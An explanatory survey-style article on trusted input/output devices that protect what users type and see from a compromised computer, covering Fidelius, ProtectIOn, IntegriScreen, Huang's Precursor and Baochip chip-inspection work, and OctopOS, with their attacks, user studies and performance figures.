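Nineteen students chose safely both times. One leaked the code, and another leaked both the login and the code. The student who leaked both had asked a researcher whether the login window was the right one, and the researcher wrongly said yes.

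Two out of 21 is a failure rate of about 10 percent, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1 and 30 percent. Issa and colleagues think the observed rate would probably be too high where security is critical. Trained defence staff might do better than students with a borrowed account, but an attacker would try to deceive them, which nobody did to the students.

Both students who leaked the code strongly agreed afterwards that they had always known which kind of application they were using, and both believed they had chosen the correct document.

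## 2018 to 2020: two working prototypes, Fidelius and ProtectIOn

People usually enter passwords, card numbers and payments in web forms, and the bank or shop receiving them already runs a server that can cooperate with a mediator. Two research groups built working devices on this basis. Researchers at Stanford University and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany published Fidelius in December 2018. A group at ETH Zurich in Switzerland analysed Fidelius's weaknesses and presented ProtectIOn in February 2020. Both designs draw an overlay on the host's picture, as the 1992 mediator did.

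### Fidelius: two small computers and an enclave

In the Fidelius prototype, a Raspberry Pi Zero, a small single-board computer, sits between the keyboard and the host. A larger Raspberry Pi 3 sits on the HDMI cable between the host and the monitor. The third trusted part, an SGX enclave in the host's processor, decrypts the keystrokes, draws the protected fields and communicates with the website's server. Unlike SGXIO, Fidelius needs no hypervisor, because the keystrokes are already encrypted when they reach the host.

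Eskandarian and colleagues wrote a *web enclave*, a minimal browser engine that works with one website at a time, rather than put a whole browser in the enclave. Chrome had about 18.8 million lines of code, and malware that exploited one error in them would have ended up inside the enclave with the user's secrets. A web developer marks a form as secure and adds the server's signature. The web enclave handles that form and its scripts, and the ordinary browser handles the rest of the page.

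The scripts have to run in the enclave because many sites check what the user types, for instance whether a card number has the right check digit. A small JavaScript interpreter in the enclave can run these checks without showing the number to the browser.

### Keys, counters and a constant stream

Each of the two devices shares its own secret key with the enclave. The user could set up the keys on a new computer before malware reaches it. If a device were added later, it and the enclave would each have to prove by attestation that they are genuine, because an attacker could impersonate either one if it skipped this step. The prototype implemented neither procedure, so the researchers installed the keys by hand.

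Encryption alone does not hide a password completely. The time between two key presses depends partly on which keys they are, and Song, Wagner and Tian showed in 2001 that this can help an attacker guess text typed over an encrypted connection. In trusted mode, the keyboard device therefore sends encrypted messages at a constant rate. Each message contains a key press if there is one to send, and otherwise a dummy value that looks the same to the host. If the device sends 20 messages a second, for example, two keys pressed within the same 50 milliseconds go out in two successive messages.

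The enclave also sends new overlays at a constant rate, since sending one after each key press would reveal when each key was pressed. The host can no longer learn a password's length by counting packets, as it could with the 1992 mediator. It might still learn something about the length when the user submits the form, because Fidelius encrypts with AES-GCM, whose ciphertext is as long as the plaintext, and Eskandarian and colleagues describe no padding to hide the length.

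A counter in every message prevents the host from replaying old ones. The messages also contain the website's name, because otherwise the host could record keystrokes meant for the bank, start a second enclave connected to the attacker's website, and replay them there. The keyboard and the display use different cryptographic keys, so the host cannot pass off a message from one as coming from the other.

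### A strip, two lights and a delay

The host controls when trusted mode begins and ends, because the browser signals to the enclave which field the user has clicked on. Moving that control into the enclave would mean moving much of the browser there too. Fidelius therefore gives the user three signs to check.

Each device has a light that comes on in trusted mode. The display device also prevents the host from drawing on a strip at the bottom of the screen. This strip shows the address of the website that will receive the data and the name of the field the user is filling in. If malware swaps two labels on the page, the strip still shows the correct name.

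A hostile host could switch trusted mode off for a fraction of a second and catch a few unencrypted keystrokes before the user notices the light change. Fidelius makes this harder by forcing a short delay whenever a device leaves trusted mode, which gives the user time to see the change and stop typing.

Eskandarian and colleagues also describe a subtler attack that uses two enclaves. A legitimate enclave supplies the display, so the strip shows the bank's address, but the keyboard sends keystrokes to the other, which is connected to the attacker's website. The user would notice that nothing appears in the field, but might already have typed half the password. To prevent this, the display and keyboard devices could exchange a fresh secret through the enclave to confirm they are connected to the same one.

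### One card number, from the key to the server

Suppose Anna wants to pay in an online shop that supports Fidelius.

1. She opens the payment page. A browser extension finds the marked form and starts a web enclave. The server checks the enclave's attestation, the enclave checks the server's identity, and the two agree on a key.
2. The enclave loads the form and checks the server's signature, which would reveal any change to the form or its scripts.
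3. Anna clicks on the card number field. The browser reports this to the enclave, which switches both devices to trusted mode. The lights come on, and the strip shows the shop's address and the name "card".
4. She presses 4. The keyboard device encrypts the 4 together with the counter and the shop's address, and sends it in the next message.
5. The operating system passes the message to the enclave, which decrypts it, checks the counter and adds a 4 to the field.
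6. The enclave draws the field with the 4 in it and encrypts the picture. The host forwards it to the display device, which decrypts it and places it over the host's picture.
7. Anna types the other digits in the same way and clicks "Place order". The browser reports the click. The enclave encrypts the whole form with the key from step 1, and the browser sends it to the server.

Malware that captures the screen during step 6 gets an empty field. The number is readable only in the keyboard and its device, the enclave, the display device and monitor, and the server. Fidelius can't prevent a careless shop from sending the number back in an ordinary web page, where the host can read it.

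The enclave can also store the card in encrypted form for the next purchase. A hostile operating system could later return an older copy, much as it could with Bumpy's saved state, so the server keeps a revision number and tells the enclave which copy is the latest.

### What the researchers built and measured

The prototype ran on a small Intel desktop computer with the Chrome browser. The researchers did not make the server changes needed to check the attestation and decrypt the form.

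With Fidelius, a key press on a login form took 201.8 milliseconds to change the screen. Most of this delay came from the display device, which treats the HDMI signal as camera input and draws over it with software made for that purpose. Excluding the display, Fidelius handled a keystroke in 10.59 milliseconds, compared with 141 in Bumpy, but Fidelius ran on a much newer computer. It added 35.3 milliseconds to the page's loading time, not counting attestation.

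The 201.8 milliseconds leave out the transfer over USB and Bluetooth, which Eskandarian and colleagues consider negligible. That is reasonable for a small field but less so for a large form. Their largest test picture had 91,100 pixels. Even at one bit per pixel, sending it would take about 30 milliseconds at Bluetooth's 3 million bits a second, on top of the 227 milliseconds they measured. They point out that Fidelius was still 2.8 times as fast as the latest Kindle, but that comparison is of limited use because people don't type much on an e-reader.

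The enclave contained 8,450 lines of trusted code, including about 3,800 for the JavaScript interpreter and 3,200 for the libraries that draw forms. This count excludes the code on the two devices, each of which also ran a complete Linux system.

### The missing zero

The group at ETH Zurich had first tried to protect input without involving the display. *IntegriKey* (Dhar, Yu and colleagues, 2017) presented a small device that plugs in between the keyboard and the host and signs what the user types. The server compares the signed input with the form it receives from the browser. If malware changes an amount in the browser, the two no longer match, and the server rejects the form.

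The group later found that a host can get past this check by hiding a zero. The table shows Anna's keystrokes when she wants to pay 100.

| Anna presses | The device records | The screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0 | 1000 | 100 |

The screen shows only 10, so Anna presses a fourth key. It then shows 100, and she submits the form. The browser sends 1000, the device signs 1000, and the server finds that the two values match. Dhar and colleagues' conference slides show the same trick on a form that sets an insulin dose, where it turns 177 units into 1777.

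Fidelius prevents this attack because the user sees the digits the enclave has received. But the ETH researchers found that the host could still mislead the user in other ways.

### Four objections to Fidelius

The host still draws the labels around the protected fields. On the insulin form in the slides, it changes the unit of a lower limit from milligrams per decilitre to milligrams per cubic centimetre. A decilitre is 100 cubic centimetres, so a user who wants a limit of 60 and converts it correctly enters 0.6. The medical device still expects decilitres and sets a limit a hundred times too low. (In the slides the user enters 6000, which is a conversion in the wrong direction, but the attack works either way.)

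A developer could put the correct unit in the field's name, and Fidelius would then show it in the strip. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect users to overlook information that isn't next to the field they are filling in. The user already has to watch two lights and a strip. The two groups disagree about what users will notice, and neither tested it.

The second objection is harder to answer. In step 7 above, the browser notifies the enclave that Anna has clicked the button. A hostile browser can report a click that never happened, at any moment. If a nurse is entering 177 units, the browser can report the click after the nurse has typed 17. The enclave then encrypts and sends a form that is genuine but unfinished. No light goes on or off in time to warn the nurse.

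The host can also draw a false mouse pointer. The user moves the false pointer to a harmless search box while the real pointer rests on a protected field, and then types into the protected field by mistake. The strip would show this, but the user would have to check it while doing something that seems to need no protection.

Fidelius depends on the enclave being secure. An attacker who extracts an attestation key, as the Foreshadow attack made possible, can imitate an enclave and collect what the user types. Dhar and colleagues add that malware can forward the attestation request to another machine, so the user's data go to the attacker's enclave. Eskandarian and colleagues expected Intel's updates or other enclave designs to solve the problem.

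### Why input cannot be safe on its own

The missing zero and the altered label have the same cause. What a person enters depends on what the person sees. Dhar and colleagues express this with a simple model. The server sends a page *m*, and [*m*] is the correct picture of it. The user looks at the picture and enters *I* = Input([*m*]). A hostile host shows a different picture, [*m*′], so the user enters

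*I*′ = Input([*m*′])

In the model, different pictures always lead to different inputs, so *I*′ is not what the user would have entered on the correct page. The device can sign *I*′ and deliver it unchanged, but the server can't determine from the signature which picture the user saw.

One remedy would be to send the server a trustworthy record of the picture along with the input. A single screenshot at the end isn't enough, because the host could show Anna 100 until she clicks and then show 1000 for the one frame that the device captures. The server would need every picture, because each one follows from the previous picture and input, and the host could have altered any that was missing. A complete video would take a lot of bandwidth to send and a lot of computation to analyse, and it could reveal other things on the user's screen.

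The alternative is for a trusted device to guarantee that the picture is correct while the user is looking at it. If the device also signs the input, the server can rely on what it receives, and in this sense input integrity requires output integrity.

It also requires protection for every input device, because the keyboard and mouse act on the same form. The mouse determines which field receives the keystrokes and when the form is complete. A host that controls the mouse can cut the user's typing short or direct it to another field without changing any keystrokes.

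The model doesn't account for people mistyping or overlooking things on a correct screen. Dhar and colleagues also claim the reverse, that output integrity is impossible without input integrity, but their proof doesn't show this. For example, someone who only reads a bank statement needs a correct display but doesn't enter anything.

### ProtectIOn: one device draws the form

ProtectIOn uses no enclave and puts everything in one mediator, the IOHub. The keyboard, mouse and monitor all plug into it. The IOHub is a Raspberry Pi 4 with two small controller boards for the input devices and an adapter for the video signal. The parts cost about 140 dollars.

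When a user opens a protected page, the server sends a signed description of the form. It lists the fields, buttons and labels, with their positions, and can include rules for valid input. A script in the page turns the description into a QR code and displays it where the form should be. The IOHub finds the QR code in the HDMI picture, checks the server's signature and draws the form over it, so the user never sees the QR code. The IOHub draws the labels as well as the fields, so the host cannot change a unit of measurement in a label. Drawing a few kinds of fields and buttons takes far less code than a browser.

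While the pointer is on the form, mouse clicks and key presses stay in the IOHub. The host can't click the submit button because the button exists only in the overlay. When the user clicks it, the IOHub signs the names and values of all fields, along with a number that the server chose for this form, so the host can't submit an old order again.

The IOHub has no network connection, so the host carries its messages, as in the 1992 design. The IOHub receives data through the QR code. To send data back, it imitates a keyboard and types the signed data into a hidden field on the page, and the script sends the contents to the server. Each character takes about 5 milliseconds, so a block of 256 takes about 1.3 seconds if the characters are typed one after another. The user doesn't have to install anything on the host, because the script arrives with the web page.

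The bank must require a signature from any customer who has an IOHub. Dhar and colleagues let a server fall back to ordinary forms for customers without the device. If the server did so for a customer who has one, malware could hide the QR code and send an unsigned order.

### Finding the real pointer

The IOHub has to track the pointer without relying on the host. It starts by pushing the pointer into the top right corner of the screen. It then adds up the mouse's movements to estimate the pointer's position, and searches for the pointer in a square of 200 by 200 pixels around that estimate. It draws its own conspicuous pointer on top. If the host moves the pointer in an unexpected way, the IOHub loses track of it and stops passing on the mouse's movements. This blocks the user but does not produce a false order.

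The IOHub found the pointer in 99.7 percent of 4,196 test frames. The roughly 13 misses occurred when the pointer was partly off the edge of the screen.

When the pointer enters the form, the IOHub dims the rest of the screen. Otherwise, the host could display a false instruction next to the genuine form, such as "Put 1 in front of all inputs" (an example from the slides). A developer can choose to freeze the rest of the screen instead, which is less intrusive but leaves a false instruction visible.

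Dhar and colleagues ran no user study. They rely on a 2012 study of *clickjacking*, in which a malicious website tricks people into clicking on something they didn't intend to. By their account, dimming was effective 98 percent of the time and freezing 97 percent, compared with 69 percent without protection. In clickjacking the browser and operating system are uncompromised, but here the attacker controls the whole screen until the pointer reaches the form. A user may read the false instruction before the screen dims and still follow it.

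### Integrity without a user action, secrecy with one

In its basic mode, ProtectIOn protects the integrity of the form without requiring the user to watch any lights or remember any keys. Malware can still draw a perfect copy of the form, including the dimmed background. If Anna enters a payment there without noticing the fraud, the attacker learns what she wanted to pay, but the server rejects the order because the IOHub has not signed it.

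A later check by the server can't protect a password, because the attacker has it once Anna types it into the false form. Dhar and colleagues therefore describe a second mode for confidential data, in which the IOHub and the server set up an encrypted connection through the QR codes and the imitated keystrokes. The server encrypts the description of the form, so the host can't read the questions or the answers. This mode can also display a bank statement that the host can't see.

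To help the user recognise the genuine form, ProtectIOn uses a secure attention sequence, such as Ctrl+Alt+Del, which the IOHub intercepts before it reaches the host. The IOHub keeps the genuine form locked until the user presses these keys, then dims the rest of the screen for a short time, such as five seconds. If the screen contains no form with a valid signature, the IOHub warns the user.

The genuine form displays a reminder to press the keys, but a false form, such as a fake login screen, will omit it and may even display a different combination. Dhar and colleagues accept this as a reasonable trade-off and suggest that secret images or security indicators could replace the key combination.

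The secret mode hides individual keystrokes from the host but still reveals how long the pointer stayed on the form and where it entered and left. Malware could also remove the QR code while the user is typing, to try to make the IOHub return the keyboard to the host. The IOHub therefore keeps the form open until the user submits or cancels it.

### Do users notice that a sign is missing?

*The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) describes the best-known experiment on missing indicators, in which 67 bank customers carried out ordinary online banking tasks. At each login, the researchers gave a stronger clue that the connection was insecure, starting by removing the browser's signs of an encrypted connection. All 63 participants whose results counted at this first step entered their passwords anyway. Since none of them stopped, the share of users who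 would have stopped is probably below 6 percent.

The researchers then removed the picture that each customer had chosen to recognise the bank's genuine page. Of the 25 participants who used their own accounts, 23 still entered their passwords. This result is directly relevant to the secret images that Dhar and colleagues suggest and to SGXIO's secret phrase. Participants who role-played with invented accounts were even less careful, so studies that use invented data may make people look more careless than they are.

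Whalen and Inkpen tracked users' eyes in 2005 and found that many glanced at the browser's lock symbol while logging in, but stopped looking for security information afterwards. Fidelius users must keep checking its indicators while they type, because the host can end trusted mode at any time.

Google later tested an indicator in a field experiment many times larger than any earlier one. The indicator was the label browsers used to show a company's verified name beside the web address. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports that most measures of users' behaviour stayed the same when the label was absent.

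All these experiments tested small signs in a browser window. A lamp on a separate device might be easier to notice, and a bank could train its staff to check it. But the user still has to react to a missing signal, and the results give little reason to expect that most people will. Eskandarian and colleagues cite two of these studies and write in their slides that "security relies on users watching indicators (in our prototype)". They suggest a secure attention sequence or a separate button as alternatives.

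### Checking ProtectIOn's speed

The ProtectIOn paper and the slides give slightly different figures for the display.

| | Paper | Slides |
|---|---|---|
| Delay per frame | 21.76 ms | 21.67 ms |
| Frames per second | 47.69 | about 46 |

The paper's delay of 21.76 milliseconds is the sum of 1.76 for finding the pointer, 14 for the QR code, and 6 for decoding it and drawing the form, so the slides probably have two digits swapped. At 21.76 milliseconds per frame, a device can process about 46 frames a second (1000 / 21.76), so the slides' frame rate is correct and the paper's 47.69 doesn't match its own delay.

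A user would see neither frame rate, because the video adapter delivers at most 25 frames a second at 1920 by 1080 pixels, less than half of the usual 60. This limit affects all of the user's work, since the whole picture passes through the device. The paper also describes the 14 milliseconds inconsistently. Its table lists them as the time the IOHub needs to detect the QR code, but its text gives them as the time the browser needs to create it. If the text is right, they would not belong in the delay per frame.

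The figure can't be compared with Fidelius's 201.8 milliseconds, which is the total delay from key press to screen. For ordinary typing, the IOHub adds only 0.17 milliseconds per key.

Dhar and colleagues count 6,304 lines of code for the overlay, the USB connection and the encryption, and another 121,899 for the device's Linux system. The Linux figure can hardly include the kernel, which is listed in the same table at 36.7 million lines, although a Raspberry Pi uses only a fraction of them.

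### IntegriScreen: a phone that watches the screen

The ETH group also worked with researchers at Oxford on a design that uses a phone instead of a device on the cables. *IntegriScreen* (Sluganovic, Ulqinaku and colleagues, 2020) places the phone in front of the computer so that its camera can see the screen. The user fills in the form as usual. The phone reads the text on the screen and sends it to the server over its own connection, and the server accepts the form only if the browser has sent the same values.

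IntegriScreen applies the same rule differently. The mediators correct the host's picture, whereas IntegriScreen has the server check that the data the browser sends matches what the host displayed. If the host hides Anna's zero, the phone reads 100 from the screen, the browser sends 1000, and the server rejects the payment.

The host could still change the page itself, so the phone downloads a description of the form from the server and checks every label against it. The phone also allows changes only to the field the user is working on, and only while the camera detects the user's hands moving. That field must stay selected for at least 300 milliseconds after a change, and for two seconds in all, so malware can't jump to another field, alter it and jump back too quickly for anyone to notice.

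| What a hostile host does | Fidelius | ProtectIOn | IntegriScreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides a digit | The overlay shows every digit | The overlay shows every digit | The server finds a mismatch |
| Changes a label | The strip shows the right name, if the user looks | The device draws the label itself | The phone raises an alarm |
| Submits the form early | The attack works | The button responds only to the user's own mouse and keyboard | The phone waits until the user presses a button on it |
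| Shows a false form to collect a password | Works if the user ignores the lights | Works if the user forgets the key combination | Works, because the host sees all typing |

IntegriScreen doesn't try to keep anything secret from the host. In return, most people already own the hardware.

In tests with simulated typing, the phone's camera detected 91 of 92 changes to a field that the user was not editing, and all 100 changes made while the page was loading. It also wrongly flagged 10 of 700 unchanged items. A Samsung Galaxy S9+ verified 98 of 100 forms within five seconds, while a Galaxy S6, three years older, verified 82.

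Some changes look like ordinary typing on camera, so only the user can catch them. Sluganovic and colleagues had 15 people enter ten test payments each while the computer carried out 56 attacks. With the phone's help, the participants corrected 51. The most successful attack changed three characters of the account number while the participant was copying it from paper or another screen. Twelve of the 15 noticed. With so few people, the true detection rate could be from about 52 to 96 percent.

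The researchers say they gave participants no hint of an attack, but they told them in written instructions that the app protects against malware that changes payments, and what to do if it raised an alarm. That may have made participants more watchful than ordinary customers, while the invented payments may have made them less so. The attack was also harder to see than a real theft. Account numbers contain check digits, so changing three characters at random almost never produces a valid number. A thief would have to replace Ben's number with one of their own, which would usually mean changing many more characters.

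## 2019 to 2026: whether the mediator itself can be trusted

Each of these designs moves trust from the host to a smaller device and assumes that the device is what its maker claims. If an attacker has swapped a chip inside it, the user is typing their most sensitive text into the attacker's hardware. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an engineer who had helped build an open-source laptop, argued in 2019 that owners have no good way to detect such a swap.

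### No hash for a chip

bunnie studios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, an essay on Huang's blog, starts with why people can reasonably trust open-source software they have never read. Experts review the code, and a hash identifies the exact version they reviewed. The user's computer can calculate the hash of its own copy just before running it. An attacker therefore has almost no time to change the program between the check and the use.

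A chip has no such number. To see a modern chip's transistors, an engineer usually strips off the metal layers and puts the chip under an electron microscope, which destroys it. A special X-ray method leaves the chip intact, but its light source fills a building, and the owner has to send the chip there and back. Factory workers, couriers, customs officers and warehouse staff also handle the device. An attacker can buy a product, alter it and return it to the shop in its original box for the next customer.

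Chips get swapped even when nobody is spying. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, describes surveying memory cards after a batch of products failed. The cards were all labelled as the same brand and size but contained many different chips.

Software hashes don't solve this, because hardware calculates them. A malicious processor can run the wrong program and report the right hash.

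Outsiders can find design errors in published hardware plans, while Intel's compression hid a serious flaw in the Management Engine for years. Huang therefore overstates his case when he concludes that open hardware is exactly as trustworthy as closed hardware. But he is right about chip substitution, because an owner can't tell from the plans which chip is in the device.

### Precursor: parts that an owner can look at

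Huang draws three rules from this. The device should be simple, the owner should be able to check everything from the keyboard to the screen, and the owner rather than the factory should create the secret keys and seal the device. He and two colleagues applied the rules in a project called Betrusted. They limited it to text and voice chat, login codes and digital currency, with no web browser or app store.

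bunnie (2020), in *Introducing... Precursor*, announced a pocket-sized version for developers. Precursor doesn't sit on a host's cables. It has its own keyboard and screen, like the PalmPilot of 1999, and the user does the private work there.

| Part | How the owner can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Take it out and hold it up to a light, since it consists only of switches and wires | The circuit that reads the switches |
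| Display | Look at the transistors on the glass through a cheap USB microscope | Changes too fine for the microscope |
| Processor design | Read the source, compile it and examine the result | Errors that the reviewers overlook |
| FPGA chip | Measure its size with X-rays and vary where the circuits go | Small changes to the chip's fixed circuits |

The display is black and white and has 336 by 536 pixels, according to Hackaday's *bunnie's Betrusted Makes First Appearance as Mobile FPGA-Based SoC Development Kit* (2020). A colour screen normally needs a controller chip with millions of transistors, and that chip could store or change what the screen shows. Huang argues that his display has too few transistors to mount an attack, so the owner hardly needs to inspect them.

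Precursor has no ready-made processor, because the processor is the hardest part to check. Instead, the owner compiles a processor design and loads it into an FPGA. A random number in the source changes which of the chip's logic cells hold which part of the processor, so an attacker who altered a few cells at the factory can't know what those cells will do. In 2016 jaseg had likewise argued that a chip maker can't predict where a customer will put a circuit.

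Random placement doesn't move the FPGA's fixed parts, such as the circuits that load and decrypt its configuration. It also makes the compiled result harder to check, because owners who use different random numbers get different configurations and can't compare hashes. An owner who distrusts the computer that compiled the design would have to compile it again on another machine with the same random number.

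### Glue, handwriting and a spinning mesh

After checking a device, the owner needs to know if anyone opens it later. Precursor's makers discuss this in *Evaluating Our Hardware Security*, an article on Crowd Supply, the site that sells Precursor. The article distinguishes *tamper resistance*, which keeps an intruder from getting the secrets, from *tamper evidence*, which shows the owner that somebody has tried.

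A flaw in Precursor's FPGA, which Ender, Moradi and Paar published in 2020, limits the device's resistance to attack. The chip reads an encrypted configuration, takes a fallback address from it and puts that address in a register that outsiders can read. An attacker can alter the ciphertext so that the chip puts a different piece of the decrypted configuration there. By repeating this, the attacker can read the whole configuration, one word at a time, without the key. Nobody can patch the flaw, because it is in the silicon. Precursor's makers tried a countermeasure that Ender, Moradi and Paar had suggested, but found ways around it.

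The attack requires access to the encrypted configuration and to a test port on the board. The makers therefore say that Precursor is only as tamper-resistant as the glue over those parts. Each device comes with transparent epoxy. After inspecting the electronics, the owner pours the epoxy over them, sealing in a piece of tissue paper with their own drawing or handwriting. An intruder would have to forge the drawing or handwriting as well as the device, which partly answers jaseg's worry about a laptop that comes back from a border check.

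The makers expect the easiest attack to be milling away the circuit board from behind and reading the contacts that remain. A well-prepared attacker could do this within hours. The makers estimate that a criminal could start a service offering this attack with a couple of hundred thousand dollars. The attack destroys the device, so the owner would probably notice, but by then the attacker has the keys. The epoxy prevents the owner from inspecting the electronics again.

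Keys in battery-powered memory can disappear the moment somebody cuts the power. That protects a short-lived secret well, but an owner who forgets to charge the device may lose the key to their savings. If this FPGA uses a battery-backed key, it must also accept unencrypted configurations, which makes it easier for an attacker to get the ciphertext.

Commercial security modules often surround their electronics with a mesh of fine conductive tracks and erase the keys if a track breaks. These meshes are hard to make because they must be fine enough that a skilled attacker can't work around them. In *Can't Touch This* (2022), jaseg and Björn Scheuermann proposed spinning the mesh around the electronics at high speed. Even a coarse mesh is then hard to bypass, because the attacker has to work on it while it is moving.

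An accelerometer on the mesh detects attempts to stop it. At 1,000 turns a minute, a sensor 5 centimetres from the axis measures

ω²*r* = (104.7 per second)² × 0.05 m ≈ 548 m/s²

which is about 56 times gravity. At half the speed, the value falls to a quarter. The researchers built a proof of concept from ordinary circuit boards and a car accelerometer. A motor that must never stop could suit a box on a desk or in a server rack, but hardly a device inside a laptop.

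### Looking through the back of a chip

In 2019, Huang lacked a way to check a chip without removing it from its board. His infrared method, IRIS, provides part of such a check. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, and ordinary camera sensors can still detect some light in that range. The owner removes the camera's infrared filter and shines a 1,070-nanometre lamp on the back of the chip. The light passes through the silicon, reflects off the lowest layer of metal and returns to the camera.

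The image is faint because the sensor has about a tenth of its normal sensitivity and a thin piece of silicon lets through about a tenth of the light. The signal is therefore roughly a hundred times weaker than in a normal photograph, so the exposure has to last several seconds. The method works only on chips packaged with their backs exposed, which are common in phones.

In one of Huang's pictures, a chip 3.9 millimetres wide spans 2,330 pixels, so each pixel covers about 1.67 micrometres. A logic gate made in a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so the owner can count the memory blocks and other large units but can't see individual gates. Some attacks are invisible even under an electron microscope because they alter only the *doping*, the traces of other elements that determine how a transistor behaves.

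Huang proposes to combine the infrared pictures with self-tests. A self-test alone isn't enough, since a hidden circuit could detect the test and supply the expected answers. But if the test mixes data from normal operation into its result, a circuit that fakes the answers needs extra memory and gates to track those data. The more data it has to track, the larger the circuit must be, until it shows up in infrared. Huang roughly calculates that a few bits would be enough in a 28-nanometre chip. He reports no trial in which someone hid such a circuit and someone else tried to find it.

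### Baochip-1x: a chip with published logic

An infrared image of a chip is more useful if the owner knows what it should show. In 2026 Huang presented a microcontroller whose design is mostly public and whose package leaves the silicon visible to infrared cameras. According to bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x*, outsiders can read the design of everything that computes on data. The closed parts include the internal bus, the USB transceiver and the analogue circuits.

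Huang compares the closed parts to wires, because data should come out of them unchanged. Testers can often check this from outside, but he admits they can't rule out a back door. A faulty bus could copy a key to the wrong place after a rare sequence of data that no tester tries. In a mediator, the USB transceiver would also handle signals straight from the host.

Huang could afford the chip because he added his processor to unused space on one that Crossbar, another company, was already making. Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x* says that both versions come from the same masks and that the manufacturer permanently disables Crossbar's features in Huang's version. An owner can see the extra circuits in infrared, but would have to trust other evidence that they are disabled.

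Because the design was public, a reader of the blog was soon able to point out that Crossbar's encryption circuit appeared to use a protection method with a weakness known since 2005. The weakness could let an attacker learn the key by measuring the chip's power use. Huang replied that he hadn't reviewed that part but found the criticism plausible. His own software adds dummy operations to its encryption, but he doesn't know how well that would withstand an expert attack. Crossbar later said it had published a response explaining its design choices.

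Huang says official certification discourages such openness. An evaluator may give a chip a lower score if its published source makes a flaw easier to find. Governments bought Starlight partly for its certificate, so their buying rules may favour chips that are harder for owners to check.

### Counting the memory

In May 2026, bunnie studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* applied the infrared method to a specific attack, in which a manufacturer could add a few kilobytes of memory that stay hidden from software until the software sends a secret sequence. An attacker could keep malicious code there, and the code would survive even if the owner erased all the memory they knew about. The extra memory wouldn't noticeably change the chip's size or power consumption.

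It would be easy to see in infrared. Even the smallest memory block is much larger than the finest detail a home-made set-up can resolve, so the owner can count the blocks and compare them with the published design. The columns inside a block are also visible, because each group of columns needs its own amplifier.

The memory rows are too fine to see. In one of the chip's memories, each row holds four words of 32 bits, so a hidden row would add 16 bytes, just enough for a 128-bit encryption key. A designer who uses the factory's standard memory blocks couldn't add a row without visibly changing the surrounding circuits. Someone who can alter the factory's own blocks might manage it, and Huang calls detection in that case a coin toss. He concludes that inspection reduces the hidden memory an attacker could use from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes. The attacker would also need to hide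 the circuits that use it.

bunnie studios' *Archive for the 'baochip' Category* (2026) says the detailed pictures behind this analysis came from a very expensive laser microscope, and that a home-made microscope shows many of the same details less clearly. An owner at home can rule out a whole extra block but should not expect to check every column.

A board with the chip costs $9.50. In *Dabao Boards Are En Route & New BIO Tools!*, bunnie (2026) reported that the first boards had left the factory on 26 June. The board is for developers and has no keyboard or screen. The chip could run a confirmation device or encrypt keystrokes, but a mediator on a full HD display line would still need an FPGA to handle 3 gigabits a second.

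### OctopOS: one computer made of several

Huang keeps the whole device simple enough to inspect. A phone can't be that simple, so *Minimizing a Smartphone's TCB for Security-Critical Programs* (Yao, Seyed Talebi and colleagues, 2023) keeps attackers away from the phone's complex parts while a sensitive program is using them.

OctopOS is an operating system that coordinates a machine split into *domains*, each with its own processor and memory. An untrusted domain with a fast processor runs Android or Linux and serves as the host. Other domains control the keyboard, the screen, the storage and the network. Further domains each run one security-critical program, and a resource manager decides which domains may use which resources. The keyboard and screen domains together do much of what a mediator does, but they are inside the machine.

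The domains communicate only through hardware mailboxes. One end of a mailbox belongs permanently to a domain, such as the screen. The resource manager can lend the other end to one domain at a time, for a fixed period and often for a fixed number of messages, and can't take it back early.

Suppose a banking program wants to ask for a password.

1. It asks the resource manager for the keyboard and screen for one minute.
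2. The manager resets both domains, which erases anything an earlier program left there, and lends their mailboxes to the banking program.
3. The program reads a status register in each mailbox to confirm that it alone has access and that the minute is really a minute.
4. It checks the fingerprints of the software in both domains, which a TPM has recorded. Each domain adds an entry when it handles its first request, so the program would notice if somebody had used the domain since the reset.
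5. It displays a secret phrase that the user agreed on with the bank, and then asks for the password.

The resource manager can refuse the request, but it can't listen in or draw over the form. A circuit called the reset guard also stops it from restarting the keyboard or screen during the session. The secret phrase is the weak step, since most customers in the experiment by Schechter and colleagues logged in even when their secret picture was missing.

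### What OctopOS trusts, and what it costs

Yao and colleagues call a component *strongly trusted* if it has to withstand an attacker who sends it malicious data, and *weakly trusted* if it only has to work correctly when nobody is attacking it. When they compare TCBs, they mostly count the strongly trusted components.

| | TrustZone | OctopOS |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly trusted | The program, the secure world's software, processor, memory, input and output devices, internal connections, protection hardware, root of trust | The program, mailboxes, reset guard, a switch for fast data transfers, root of trust |
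| Also needed to guarantee that the program can run whenever it has to | The ordinary operating system | Resource manager and storage domain |

OctopOS has a larger TCB than the table suggests if we use the same definition as for the other designs. The microcontrollers, their memory and the drivers still have to work correctly, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they must all be free of back doors. Separating the domains helps against software attacks, but it leaves the problem Huang raised, that someone could swap a chip before the device is sold.

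The prototype runs on a development board that combines an ARM processor with an FPGA. The FPGA holds seven simple microcontrollers: two for trusted programs, one for the resource manager, and one each for input, output, storage and network. The domains are not completely separate, since they share a clock and some share a power supply. A Raspberry Pi emulates the TPM.

Yao and colleagues estimate that the extra circuits need about 166.4 million transistors, 162.4 million of them for memory. A current phone chip had about 15 billion, which gives

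166.4 million / 15 billion ≈ 1.1%

They put the likely cost at 1 to 2 percent, but the prototype's screen is a text terminal. Storing one full 1920 by 1080 picture in the output domain, using the same kind of memory, would take about 299 million more transistors (1920 × 1080 pixels × 24 bits × 6 transistors per bit), nearly tripling the total. Separate memory chips would be cheaper but would add more parts to trust.

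Ordinary programs hardly slow down. A test that sorted files from a network drive took 3.86 seconds, compared with 3.84 on a conventional design. Trusted programs are much slower. Reading a 1-megabyte file, hashing it and sending the hash took 1.75 seconds instead of 0.23. The network delivered 0.567 megabits a second to a trusted program, compared with 943 to an ordinary one. The banking program started in 2.38 seconds, which a customer could probably accept.

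### What has been proved

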